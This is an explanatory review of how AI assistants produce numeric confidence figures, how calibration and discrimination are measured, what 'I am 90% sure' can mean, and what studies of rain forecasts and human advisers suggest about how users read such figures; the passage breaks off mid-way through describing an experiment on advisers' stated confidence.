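# How users interpret numeric confidence statements from AI assistants

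## Confidence figures and how their accuracy is measured

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are chat programs built on large language models, which learn to continue a piece of writing by training on huge amounts of text. They write fluently whether or not the answer is right, so users need another way to tell reliable answers from doubtful ones. One proposal is to give each answer a confidence figure, which can be a percentage or a label such as "high confidence". Computer scientists have studied how well these figures predict whether answers are right, and psychologists and interface researchers have studied how people interpret them.

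In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed people a screenshot in which a user asks a chatbot for the recommended oral dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. The chatbot replies that treatment typically starts at 100 mg twice daily, and in one version a line under the reply gives a confidence of 85%. A user learns little from that figure without knowing where it came from. The researchers chose it themselves, and they put the same 85% under another version of the reply, which gave a wrong starting dose of 500 mg.

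### Where the figure comes from

A working system can get its figure in four ways, and they do not measure the same thing.

One way to get a confidence figure from a language model is to use its *token probabilities*. The model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word, and before each one it computes a probability for every token that could come next. This makes it easy to get a confidence figure for a multiple-choice question. A researcher can ask the model for a letter, read the probabilities of A, B, C and D, and rescale them to add up to one. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) used this method with GPT-3.5 and PaLM2, two models that are now old. In the paper's illustration, the model picks C because it has the highest probability of the four, although that probability is only 0.46.

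Longer answers run over several tokens, whose probabilities must be combined into one score. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) uses the geometric mean, so that long answers do not score low merely for being long. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 scores √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. This score measures how strongly the model expected those words at that point in the text, which may differ from the chance that they are true. Kim and Kang kept each answer fixed, so the number of correct answers stayed the same, and changed only the text before it. Across five open models and four sets of questions, the mean score was 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it.

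Another way to get a confidence figure, usually called P(True), is to ask the model whether its own answer is true. The researcher shows the model the question and the proposed answer, asks for "true" or "false", and uses the probability of the "true" token as the confidence. Steyvers and colleagues used this method for trivia questions with short free-text answers, which have no lettered options to compare.

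One can also ask the model to write a percentage. A typical prompt, from *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), repeats the question and answer, followed by a request for a number from 0 ("completely unsure") to 100 ("absolutely certain"). The model generates this number as text and need not base it on its token probabilities. Models tend to write figures that are too high (*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, 2026).

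The last method, which researchers call self-consistency, measures how often a model gives the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly. If seven of ten replies agree, the confidence figure is 70%. This requires neither access to the model's internals nor the model's own assessment of its confidence. The approach is popular, accounting for 13 of the 27 confidence methods that *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares. Ten of the others use token probabilities and four use the model's own assessment. The weakness of self-consistency is that a model that repeats the same mistake ten times will score 100%.

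None of the four methods is clearly the best. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares self-consistency, written percentages and P(True) on 50 hard science questions, using the small model GPT-4.1 mini. The rank correlation with correctness (0 means no relation, 1 a perfect one) was 0.31 for self-consistency, 0.21 for written percentages and 0.19 for P(True). With only 50 questions, these differences could easily be due to chance, and written percentages did best on another measure. On competition mathematics, written percentages were close to useless because the researchers could extract one in only 3 of 50 cases, and the values hardly varied.

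*Model confidence* is the probability that an answer is correct, computed from the model's token probabilities by P(True) or another method. *Stated confidence* is the percentage or label that the assistant or its interface gives with the answer.

### What users of current assistants see

Users mostly don't see confidence figures. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, tells the assistant to express uncertainty in conversational language, such as "I think" or "I'm not sure", and to avoid percentages unless the user or developer asks for them (OpenAI, 2025). *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) says the document covers both ChatGPT and the developer API, but also calls it a "north star", so the Model Spec is better evidence of what OpenAI wants than of what every reply contains.

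A user who asks "how sure are you?" gets a percentage written in the reply, but few seem to ask. In a survey by Warren and colleagues of 1,000 American adults who use AI at least monthly, asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common ways of checking an answer, while looking things up online and reviewing the chatbot's sources were among the most common. The big assistants also offer source links by default, and Warren and colleagues describe these links as a common design in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

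Chat windows don't show token probabilities, and developers are losing access to them too. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) explained how a programmer could request the probability of each token in a reply, along with those of a few alternative tokens. But Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models, lists the feature as unsupported for reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, programmers report that several GPT-5 models still return the probability of the chosen token, but that requests for the alternatives, which the multiple-choice method above needs, often end in a server error.

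Some figures that appear on screen rate an answer's sources. NewsGuard (2026) has a browser extension that shows its trust scores for news sites beside the sources ChatGPT and Gemini cite. A high score applies to the website, and the assistant may still have misread the page. *Confidence percentages are theater* (Unless, 2026) criticizes AI tools in business software that print 87% or a green bar beside an answer when nobody has measured the figure against results. It is an opinion piece by a software vendor with something to sell, and it doesn't estimate how common the practice is.

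OpenAI prefers words, but people hear different odds in the same word, which is the main reason researchers keep proposing numbers. In a 2019 experiment, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports containing words such as "very unlikely" and asked what range of probabilities the writers had in mind. On average, the readers' ranges overlapped with the official ones by 32%. Printing the official range in brackets after the word raised the overlap to 66%, while putting it behind a link or a pop-up did little. Models and people also interpret some of these words differently. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, had 19 models put numbers on 11 expressions. The models ranked the expressions as people do, but they put "possible" at about 51 on average, against about 37 for people. Ballon,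 in *When “Probably” Isn’t Enough*, reports on a University of Southern California study in which models and people differed on 13 of 17 phrases; people took "likely" to mean roughly two-thirds, and GPT-4 often put it closer to four-fifths. A number avoids this confusion. It also makes the assistant's record checkable, since nobody can judge how often "I think" should come true without first deciding what probability it stands for.

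### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence figures can be checked for calibration and discrimination. *Calibration* is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If an assistant is well calibrated, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. *Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of whether the figures match the actual accuracy.

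The standard measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width. In each bin, compare the average confidence with the share of answers that were right. Then average those differences, giving each bin a weight according to how many answers it holds:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

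$N$ is the total number of answers, $M$ is the number of bins, and $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$. The terms conf and acc are the average confidence and the accuracy in that bin. A score of zero means perfect calibration.

Suppose an assistant gives twenty answers, ten at 90% and ten at 60%:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 8 | 2 | 80% | 0.10 |
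| 60% | 10 | 4 | 6 | 40% | 0.20 |

Each bin holds half the answers, so ECE = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15. On average, the confidence figures differ from the actual accuracy by 15 percentage points.

For discrimination the usual measure is the area under the curve, AUC (some papers write AUROC). The curve in question is a plot of hits against false alarms, but there is a simpler way to read the number. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random. AUC is the probability that the right one has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half:

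$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{N_{\text{right}}\,N_{\text{wrong}}}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\Bigl[I(C_i > C_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,I(C_i = C_j)\Bigr]$$

$C_i$ is the confidence of right answer $i$, $C_j$ is the confidence of wrong answer $j$, and $I$ equals 1 when the condition in its brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Random confidence figures would give a value of 0.5, and a value of 1 means that every right answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one.

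In the example there are 12 right answers and 8 wrong ones, which makes 96 pairs. The right answer has the higher figure in 8 × 6 = 48 pairs, and the wrong answer has the higher figure in 8. The other 8 × 2 + 4 × 6 = 40 pairs are ties, which count as half each and so add 20. The AUC is therefore (48 + 20) / 96, or about 0.71. The formula that Steyvers and colleagues print counts ties as zero. This makes little difference with token probabilities, which are rarely equal, but a large one with round percentages. Here it would cut the AUC to 0.50, the value for guesswork, although the 90% answers were right twice as often as the others.

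ECE can improve while AUC stays the same or falls. If the 90% answers are relabelled as 80% and the 60% answers as 40%, ECE drops to zero but AUC stays at 0.71, because the order of the answers has not changed. If all twenty answers are instead labelled 60%, ECE is again zero, because twelve of the twenty are right, but AUC falls to 0.5 and the figure no longer helps users decide which answer to check. A low ECE alone is therefore weak evidence that a confidence figure will be useful to someone with one answer in front of them.

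ECE also does not show whether confidence is too high or too low. In Kim and Kang's tests, the token score's average ECE was almost the same after the bare question (0.309) as after the original prompt (0.308). But the score was too low in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set after the bare question, and too high in all 20 after the original prompt. Its AUC did change, from 0.568 to 0.757. The models' written percentages had an AUC of 0.702, so which kind of figure looked better by that measure depended on the preceding text.

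Both measures also need many answers. An assistant whose 90% figures are perfectly calibrated will still get eight or fewer of ten such answers right about a quarter of the time, so the first row of the table doesn't prove overconfidence. Collecting enough answers is hard in experiments with people, who tire after judging too many. Steyvers and colleagues gave each participant 40 questions and had to pool everyone's estimates to compute ECE.

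### Three things to measure in the user

Researchers apply the same arithmetic to users' own estimates as to the assistant's figures. Studies of users' estimates often fail to distinguish between three quantities.

*Human confidence* is the user's own estimate of the probability that the AI's answer is correct. *Attributed confidence* is how sure the user thinks the AI is. Someone who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and reads a reply that firmly names Sydney, will put attributed confidence near 100% and human confidence at zero. The two are probably closer for users who know nothing about the subject, which may be why they are easily confused. *Reliance* is whether the user accepts, checks or rejects the answer. It depends on the stakes and the alternatives as well as on belief, so a patient who thinks a dose is 95% likely to be right may still phone the pharmacist.

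The experiments by Steyvers and colleagues measured model confidence and human confidence. Participants read a question and the model's explanation, without seeing the model's confidence, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. These estimates are human confidence, and they matched the model's accuracy less well than model confidence did. The paper sometimes describes them as "human perception of this confidence", meaning the model's. That would be attributed confidence, but participants were not asked how confident they thought the model was.

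On the multiple-choice questions, participants then gave their own answer, which matched the model's in 82% of cases. This figure doesn't measure their confidence in the model's answers, because some participants would have picked the same option unaided. Others had no better guess of their own, so it was sensible to follow an answer they only half believed. When participants departed from the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those same questions were right 39% of the time.

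Warren and colleagues asked participants to rate, on separate five-point scales, how accurate the response was, how much they would trust the chatbot's responses, and how likely they were to use it. The accuracy rating is close to a measure of human confidence, but four out of five is not a probability, so it cannot be used in the ECE formula. The trust question is about the chatbot's responses in general, and the question about use measures intention, which may differ from what people do with a real answer about a real drug. None of these questions measures how sure the chatbot seemed.

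## What "90% confident" can mean

Suppose an assistant gives the starting dose of labetalol as 100 mg twice daily and adds that it is "90% confident". The user doesn't know what the 90% is a percentage of. The figure has at least six possible meanings, and in a single reply it can be true under some of them and false under others.

The *single-answer reading* treats the figure as the chance that this particular answer is correct. Someone deciding whether to take a tablet needs to know that chance, but it is hard to say what would make the figure true, since the answer is either right or wrong. The *track-record reading* treats the figure as the share of past answers that were correct. The figure is true if somebody graded the answers that the assistant had marked 90% and found about nine in ten of them right, even if today's answer is wrong.

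If the reply is long, the user may take 90% as the share of its claims that are right. A reply that makes ten claims about labetalol and gets nine right meets this standard even if the wrong one is the dose. This is a long way from a 90% chance that the whole reply is right. If each of the ten claims had a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, all ten would be right only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the time. (Errors in one reply probably cluster, which would raise that figure somewhat.)

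A user who sees source links beside the answer may take "90% confident" to mean that nine of the ten pages the assistant found give the same dose. The dose could still be wrong, for instance if eight of those nine pages copied an error from the ninth.

On the *conviction reading*, the figure is the strength of the AI's belief or commitment. A person who says "I'm 90% sure" is telling the truth if that is how sure they are, whatever the facts about the drug. It is less clear what would make the same statement true for an assistant. Model confidence is the closest thing anyone can measure.

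Finally, users may take the figure as a sign of how much work or checking went into the answer (the *effort reading*). A percentage is a poor measure of effort because nobody knows what 100% checking would be. Still, this reading would be roughly right if the assistant had looked up the dose in a drug reference, and wrong if it had produced the number the same way as the rest of its text.

The number is also a little vague. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) point out in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* that people treat multiples of five as round, approximate numbers, while a figure like 52 implies precision. A user may therefore read "90%" as "about nine in ten", in which case an assistant that is right 88% of the time when it says this has not misled them. A figure like "91.3%" would suggest that it came from a measurement.

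### Can a single answer have a probability?

The single-answer reading raises an old dispute about what probabilities are. The frequency account defines a probability as the share of repeated cases of the same kind in which something happens. The degree-of-belief account defines it as how strongly someone believes something, which can be about a single case that will never recur.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach defended the frequency account in *Probability and Induction*, a chapter of his 1938 book *Experience and Prediction*. His main argument is that no single event can confirm or refute a probability. Take the claim that a die has a 5/6 chance of landing on something other than one. Throwing a one doesn't refute the claim, since it allows a 1/6 chance of that result, and throwing a four doesn't show that the chance was 5/6 rather than 3/4. Likewise, a user who finds out that the dose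 in the labetalol answer was right learns almost nothing about whether 90% was the correct figure.

Reichenbach concludes that a probability always belongs to a class of cases. When a physician thinks that a patient with tuberculosis will very probably die, the probability is the frequency of death among similar patients. Reichenbach then raises the objection that if the patient is our friend, we want to know whether our friend will be among the few who recover, and he asks how statistics about other people can help.

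Reichenbach answers that we have to act, and that acting on the more probable outcome gives us the most successes in the long run. He calls the statement about the single case a "posit", which we treat as true for the purpose of acting, as a gambler does when betting on a horse. We judge how good a bet it is by the frequency in the class. On this view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hans Reichenbach* explains, talk of a single case's probability is "fictive" or elliptical, short for a claim about a class that the speaker has left out. "90% confident" would then be a claim about a track record that the speaker hasn't specified.

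A user may ask only one medical question in their life, but Reichenbach argues that the long run can include events of very different kinds, so that question belongs to the same series as all the user's other decisions. This works well enough for someone who asks an assistant many small questions. It is less reassuring when one mistake could be fatal, because no further decisions would follow.

On the degree-of-belief account, "90% confident" can apply to a single answer without reference to a class of similar answers. Someone who is 90% sure of the dose should be willing to pay up to 90 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the dose is right. But they can be sincerely 90% sure for bad reasons. The user wants a degree of belief worth sharing, which again raises the question of what evidence it should rest on.

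A version of this dispute exists in medicine. Jonathan Fuller has argued that doctors should interpret probabilities as degrees of belief about the individual patient, because this avoids some important problems with group statistics. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, replies that this misses the real difficulty of deciding which objective considerations should shape the belief. A doctor who switches from "90% of such patients" to "I am 90% sure about you" still has to decide which other patients are relevant to the estimate.

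### One case, many classes

This difficulty is known as the reference class problem. A *reference class* is the set of cases over which a percentage is calculated, and any single case belongs to many such classes, usually with different rates.

The logician John Venn described the problem in the nineteenth century with an invented patient, John Smith, who is English and has tuberculosis. Suppose that nine in ten English people who go to live in Madeira are harmed by it, and that nine in ten people with tuberculosis are helped. Both statistics can be true, but they support opposite answers about whether John Smith should go. Venn thought that we would probably rely on the tuberculosis statistic, because the lungs have more to do with health than a birthplace does, but he noted that this knowledge comes from outside the two statistics. The statistics alone don't show whether English people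 with tuberculosis mostly die in Madeira or mostly recover there.

Choosing a reference class is easier when one class lies inside another. Reichenbach's rule is to take the narrowest class for which we have reliable statistics. To estimate a forty-year-old man's risk of dying from tuberculosis, we would use the death rate among forty-year-old men with the disease or, if an X-ray is available, among those whose lungs look like his. We can ignore details that don't affect the death rate, such as the first letter of his name. A narrower class resembles the case more closely but contains fewer cases, so its statistics are usually less reliable.

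The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry calls the rule no help. For example, the rule doesn't settle whether astrological theories belong in the class when we judge how probable general relativity was before the evidence came in. This criticism is fair for scientific theories, which have no agreed classes or records. It applies less to an assistant that answers thousands of questions a day, because a developer can sort the answers by subject and grade them. But Venn's problem can still arise. If answers about drug doses are usually wrong and answers with a source link are usually right, it is unclear how much a user should trust a dose given with a link.

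Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the other main accounts of probability, including versions of the degree-of-belief account, have their own form of the problem that the frequency account faces. The versions that escape it place so few limits on probabilities that it becomes unclear why anyone should be guided by them. Hájek proposes treating every probability as relative to some condition. The same answer can then have a 70% chance of being right given that it is about a dose, and a 90% chance given that it is marked 90%, without contradiction. The user still has to choose which probability to act on, and Hájek concedes that this practical problem remains.

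### A calibrated figure that misleads

For example, an assistant might have marked 200 answers "90%" and been right on 180 of them. Forty of the 200 were about drug doses.

| Past answers | Number | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked 90%, about drug doses | 40 | 28 | 70% |
| Marked 90%, about anything else | 160 | 152 | 95% |
| All answers marked 90% | 200 | 180 | 90% |
| All answers, at every confidence level | – | – | 75% |

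If a user asks about a dose and gets an answer marked 90%, the number to use under Reichenbach's rule is 70%, the rate for the narrowest class in the table that the answer belongs to. The 75% is a worse guide because it includes answers that the assistant marked as doubtful. It happens to be closer to 70% than the label is, so a user who ignored the label and went by the assistant's general reputation would, by luck, do better here than one who believed the label. On any other subject, the same user would badly underrate answers that are right 95% of the time.

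The label is still perfectly calibrated over the 200 answers. At 90%, 36 of the 40 dose answers should have been right, but 28 were. Of the other 160, 144 should have been right, and 152 were. The shortfall of 8 and the excess of 8 cancel, so this bin adds nothing to the expected calibration error. Sorting the answers by subject as well as by confidence would give an error of 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.08.

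The poor result on doses is very unlikely to be due to chance. If dose answers marked 90% were really right 90% of the time, a sample of 40 would contain 28 or fewer right answers less than once in 2,000 tries. But the 70% is a rough estimate. With only 40 answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 82%. Narrower topics soon have too few answers for a useful estimate. If four of the 40 answers were about labetalol and three of those were right, the rate would be 75%, but the plausible range would run from about 30% to 95%.

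Knowing about the split would help the user decide which answers to check. Of the 20 mistakes in the 200 answers, 12 are in the 40 dose answers. Checking all the dose answers finds those 12, while checking 40 answers at random finds four on average. Reichenbach justifies his rule with a similar calculation. If an event happens half the time in some class, betting on it every time wins half the bets. If the class splits into equal halves with rates of 1/4 and 3/4, betting against the event in the first half and for it in the second wins three-quarters of the bets.

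Whether the wrong number leads to a wrong decision depends on the stakes. If a check always catches a mistake, it is worth making when the chance of a mistake multiplied by the harm the mistake would cause is greater than the burden of checking. With a 10% chance of error, the harm has to be more than ten times the burden. With a 30% chance, a little over three times is enough. Users whose stakes fall between these two thresholds will trust the label and accept an answer about a dose that they should have checked.

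The user cannot calculate the 70% without the graded answers. Developers can test for the problem by measuring calibration separately in each subject. Computer scientists call a model *multicalibrated* if its stated confidence matches its accuracy in every group on a chosen list. Somebody still has to choose the list, and each group needs enough answers to measure accuracy.

An interface can also name the reference class. *Communicating Uncertainty in Explanations of the Outcomes of Machine Learning Models* (Zukerman and Maruf, 2024) gives two versions of a message for an imagined retirement village where an AI predicts which residents are at risk of heart disease. One says that, based on its past performance, the AI is 90% confident that the resident is at risk. The other adds that the AI was right about 180 of 200 residents "like you", meaning those with the same age, blood pressure and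 level of triglycerides (a fat in the blood). The second version is more informative because it shows how many cases there were and what they had in common. In another version the count is 18 out of 20, which is also 90% but much weaker evidence. The reference class problem remains, though, because the resident in the example smokes ten cigarettes a day and the 200 residents were not matched to her on smoking.

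### "I am 90% sure" and "there is a 90% chance"

Psychologists have found a similar division in how ordinary people think about uncertainty. *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty* (Ülkümen, Fox and Malle, 2016) suggests that the long dispute over probability reflects most people's mixed intuitions. It builds on Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1982 distinction between *external* uncertainty, which lies in how things like a die or the weather will behave, and *internal* uncertainty, which lies in the state of our own knowledge. "There is a 90% chance" suggests external uncertainty, while "I am 90% sure" suggests internal uncertainty.

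Kahneman and Tversky further divided each kind in two. People can judge external uncertainty from how often similar cases turned out a certain way, or from the tendencies of the particular case. They can judge internal uncertainty by weighing reasons, or by how confident they feel. The first two correspond closely to the track-record and single-answer readings, and the feeling of confidence corresponds to the conviction reading. Perhaps one short phrase can prompt so many interpretations because people already have several ways of thinking about uncertainty, and the wording only weakly suggests one of them.

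The theory fairly clearly predicts that when an AI says "I am 90% sure", users will lean towards the conviction reading and judge the figure by what they think of the assistant, because the phrase places the uncertainty in the speaker. "There is a 90% chance that this is right" should sound more like a fact about the answer, or about answers of its kind. Experiments with human speakers have tested parts of this prediction, but the results may not carry over to AI assistants, which are unusual speakers.

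Most questions people ask an assistant already have an answer. The recommended dose of labetalol is in the reference books, so "there is a 90% chance that the recommended dose is 100 mg" sounds strange, and "I'm 90% sure" is more natural. The wording that suits factual questions best is therefore also the most likely to suggest conviction, although researchers test the figure by counting right answers.

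Some answers contain both kinds of uncertainty. An assistant might be 90% sure that a drug works for 60% of patients. A hurried reader could easily conclude that the drug has a 90% chance of working, when the 90% is the assistant's confidence in the claim and the 60% is the share of patients the drug helps. Fox and Ulkumen (2011) include a related distinction from earlier research, between confidence that a given prediction is correct and uncertainty about the possible values of an unknown quantity. A user who hears that the assistant is "90% confident" that the right dose is 100 mg has been told only the first. If the answer is wrong, the right dose might be 200 mg or 50 mg, and the user can't tell from the percentage how far off the answer is.

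Between people, a first-person statement also has social consequences. Ulmer and colleagues review research showing that a speaker who says "I am sure" commits more strongly to the claim and faces more scrutiny if it turns out wrong. Confident speakers persuade at first but lose credibility once listeners discover their mistakes. People therefore have a reason to use the word "sure" carefully, and listeners have a reason to take it seriously. An assistant has no reputation to protect in a conversation with a stranger. It is careful about saying "I am 90% sure" only if its developers trained it to be, so a user who trusts the phrase as much as they would from a colleague may be relying on caution that isn't there.

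### What each reading would justify

If 90% really is the chance that this answer is right, the user can decide whether to check it by considering how much harm a mistake would do. Even an unlikely outcome can be worth acting on. In an example of Reichenbach's, a friend has a one-third chance of arriving by train. It is still worth going to the station, because it would be worse for the friend to find nobody there than for the trip to be wasted. If the chance were one in a hundred, it would be better to stay at home.

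An assistant's track record justifies relying on its stated confidence as long as the new question resembles the graded ones. A user with an unusual question, such as the dose for a patient with failing kidneys, has less reason to rely on a record made up mostly of ordinary questions. Checking the answer against another source is sensible in that case, even when the record is excellent.

If "90% confident" means that 90% of the claims are right, the user can accept the general picture but should check any claim they plan to act on, since the figure doesn't show which claims are wrong. If it measures agreement among sources, checking another similar web page adds little. It is more useful to check a source that is unlikely to have copied from the others, such as the manufacturer's official leaflet.

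Confidence figures are useful if correct answers tend to get higher figures than incorrect ones, because the user can then check the answers with the lowest figures first. An assistant's confidence is not in itself a reason to accept its answer.

If "90% confident" describes how much effort the assistant put into checking, the user could reasonably accept whatever it checked. For example, if the assistant looked up the standard dose in the official label, the user can spend their time on whether that dose suits the patient. But the percentage doesn't show what the assistant checked, so the user has to open the cited page to see whether the dose is there. If there is no cited page, the safe course is to check the answer as if nobody had checked it.

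## How people read percentages from weather forecasters and human advisers

Weather forecasters gave the public percentages long before chatbots did, usually without explaining what the percentages referred to. Chances of rain first appeared in American newspapers and broadcasts in 1965. Psychologists have since studied how people understand these forecasts and how they judge human advisers who say how sure they are. Many predictions about AI assistants start from these experiments.

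### A 30% chance of rain

Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked 750 people in five cities what that forecast means. Participants chose the best and worst of three readings: that it will rain in 30% of the region, for 30% of the time, or on 30% of days like tomorrow. They then explained the forecast in their own words.

When meteorologists forecast a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, they mean that in weather like today's, at least a trace of rain falls the next day in three cases out of ten. Two other readings, that it will rain in 30% of the area or for 30% of the day, imply that rain is certain.

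| City | Participants | Chances of rain in the mass media | Most popular reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 103 | since 1965 | days |
| Amsterdam | 117 | since 1975 | time |
| Berlin | 219 | since the late 1980s | time |
| Milan | 203 | on the internet only | time |
| Athens | 108 | none | time |

About two-thirds of New Yorkers chose the "days" reading, compared with a fifth to a third of people in the European cities. Europeans also most often called it the worst reading. One person in Milan said, "A percentage of days is most absurd."

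People who had lived with percentage forecasts for more of their lives were only slightly more likely to choose "days", the correct reading (the correlation was 0.2). Forecasts rarely explained the figure, and some explanations added to the confusion. The Dutch weather service's website described a 30–70% chance as both "possible" and "in some places", which encourages people to read the percentage as the share of the region that will get rain. Even Vankita Brown, a social scientist who studied the public's understanding of forecasts for the US National Weather Service, told Connecticut Public (2014) that she wasn't sure how to interpret a 20% chance of rain.

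When people explained the forecast in their own words, some gave readings that were not on the list. Several thought that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain, which resembles reading an assistant's 90% as agreement among its sources. Others thought the figure described the amount of rain. But many just repeated that there was a 3 in 10 chance of rain tomorrow. The list didn't include this single-answer reading, so anyone who held it had to pick something else. The survey therefore shows that people disagree about the reference class when they have to name one, but it probably overstates how many would think of regions or hours unprompted.

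An older survey suggests that people's answers depend heavily on the options they are offered. In 1980 Allan Murphy and colleagues put a similar question to 79 residents of Eugene, Oregon, most of them college students. Two of the four options described a 30% chance of a single event, and nearly all respondents chose one of these: 39% chose rain at a particular point, such as their own house, and 56% chose rain somewhere in the area. Rain for 30% of the time and rain over 30% of the area got 3% each. Murphy's team concluded that people understand the probability but not the event it refers to. Gigerenzer and colleagues agree that the number itself causes little trouble, but attribute the confusion to the missing reference class. The two surveys offered different options to different kinds of people, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right.

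The misreadings had little effect on what people said they would do. People who chose "days" said they would take an umbrella on an hour's errand if the chance of rain were at least 56%, on average, compared with 54% for those who chose "time" and 51% for those who chose "region". A misreading can matter more in medicine. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a psychiatrist who told patients that Prozac, an antidepressant, carried a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. Many thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters. The psychiatrist began saying instead that three to five of every ten patients have such problems, and patients seemed less anxious. This is one doctor's impression, but it shows how people can assume a different reference class from the one intended without either side noticing.

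The paper proposes that forecasts state which class of events the percentage refers to. A forecast of a 30% chance of rain would explain that the number doesn't refer to how long, where or how much it will rain, and that some rain follows in three out of ten cases when meteorologists make this prediction. The study didn't test this wording. Some Italian websites already carried similar explanations, and most respondents in Milan still chose another interpretation, but there is no evidence that they had seen those websites.

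### "I am 80% certain" and "there is an 80% probability"

Psychologists have also tested whether people interpret "I am 80% certain" differently from "there is an 80% probability". In one experiment in *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty*, 128 students read pairs of statements such as Colin's "I am 70% sure I'll win the poker tournament" and Shane's "I think there is a 70% chance I'll win the poker tournament". They then decided which speaker was thinking about his own skill and which about the skill of all the players. The researchers expected people to link "sure" with the particular case and a feeling of knowing, and "chance" with how often things happen. Among the 105 students who always matched the two thoughts to different speakers, answers fitted this prediction on an average of 7.8 of 10 items, compared with 5 expected from guessing. But the students saw both wordings side by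 side, which draws attention to a difference that someone reading a single reply might miss.

The two wordings differ in the subject ("I am" or "there is") and in the term ("certain" or "probability"). Erik Løhre and Karl Halvor Teigen ran five studies of such statements in 2016, but none of them separated the two differences fully. Fox and Ülkümen (2017), in *Comment on Løhre & Teigen (2016)*, did so with 192 online participants, who rated eight sentences about rain tomorrow on two four-point scales. The first ran from the speaker's own opinion to objective facts, computation or consensus. The second ran from "most of the current signs point to rain tomorrow" to the thought that it usually rains after signs like these. Four of the sentences scored as follows:

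| "… that it will rain tomorrow" | Opinion (1) to facts (4) | Current signs (1) to similar days (4) |
|---|---|---|
| I am 80% certain | 2.22 | 2.28 |
| It is 80% certain | 3.04 | 2.28 |
| I think there is an 80% probability | 2.01 | 2.46 |
| There is an 80% probability | 3.12 | 2.38 |

Across all eight sentences, the impersonal subject made statements sound about one point more objective. Using "probability" or "chance" instead of "certain" or "sure" moved the second rating by only 0.13 points, which is barely statistically significant (p = 0.037). If users respond to assistants the same way, changing "I am 90% sure" to "there is a 90% chance" would make the figure sound more factual but would lead few people to think of a track record.

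Wording also affects whether people act on advice. *"I am uncertain" vs "It is uncertain"* (Juanchich, Gourdon-Kanhukamwe and Sirota, 2017) reports that participants in Løhre and Teigen's 2016 studies thought a 60% probability in the impersonal form was enough to advise a patient to take a new treatment, but wanted about 69% in the "I am" form. One possible reason is that people reserve "sure" for higher probabilities, so "I am 60% sure" may sound half-hearted. In *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty*, students gave events an average probability of 75% when they preferred the "sure" wording and 53% when they preferred "chance".

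Other results point the opposite way. In unpublished work from 1997 that Juanchich and colleagues describe, Craig Fox and Bertram Malle asked people to choose between two houses. An expert was "95% sure" that one would survive an earthquake and believed there was "a 95% chance" that the other would. Between 60% and 70% chose the house the expert was "95% sure" about. Most people also preferred the "sure" wording from a professor and the "chance" wording from an undergraduate.

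Juanchich and colleagues found a similar pattern when 81 psychology students judged verbal predictions about football. If the speaker had watched every match for five years, "I am almost certain" made him seem more knowledgeable than "It is almost certain". If he knew little about the league, the impersonal form made him seem more knowledgeable. Students' willingness to bet on the prediction followed the same pattern, but the effect fell just short of significance (p = 0.07). The sample was small, but the idea is plausible because an expert's personal judgment is more useful than a novice's.

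### Confidence as a sign of competence

Listeners often can judge an adviser only by how confident the adviser sounds. Paul Price and Eric Stone tested how people respond to that confidence in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004). College students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that each of 24 stocks would rise. One was reasonably well calibrated, and the other gave more extreme probabilities than the results justified. Both correctly predicted the direction of the same number of stocks. Two-thirds of the students would still have preferred to hire the overconfident adviser, according to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001).

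In the paper's third experiment, the overconfident adviser's figures also affected how many correct predictions students thought the adviser had made. Price and Stone call this the *confidence heuristic*, the assumption that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. Users might similarly overestimate the record of an AI assistant that wrote 95% where 75% was accurate.

Feedback about an adviser's accuracy can undo the persuasive effect of stated confidence. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, had 184 people guess the weights of strangers from photographs of their heads and shoulders. A fictional adviser, who had supposedly seen the whole body, then gave a ten-pound range and a percentage, as in "Your advisor is 65% confident that the person's weight is between 90–99 lbs". The adviser was about 95% confident for some participants and about 30%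 confident for others. Over the first five photographs, the adviser was either always right or always wrong, and participants learned the true weight each time. Five more photographs followed without percentages or feedback.

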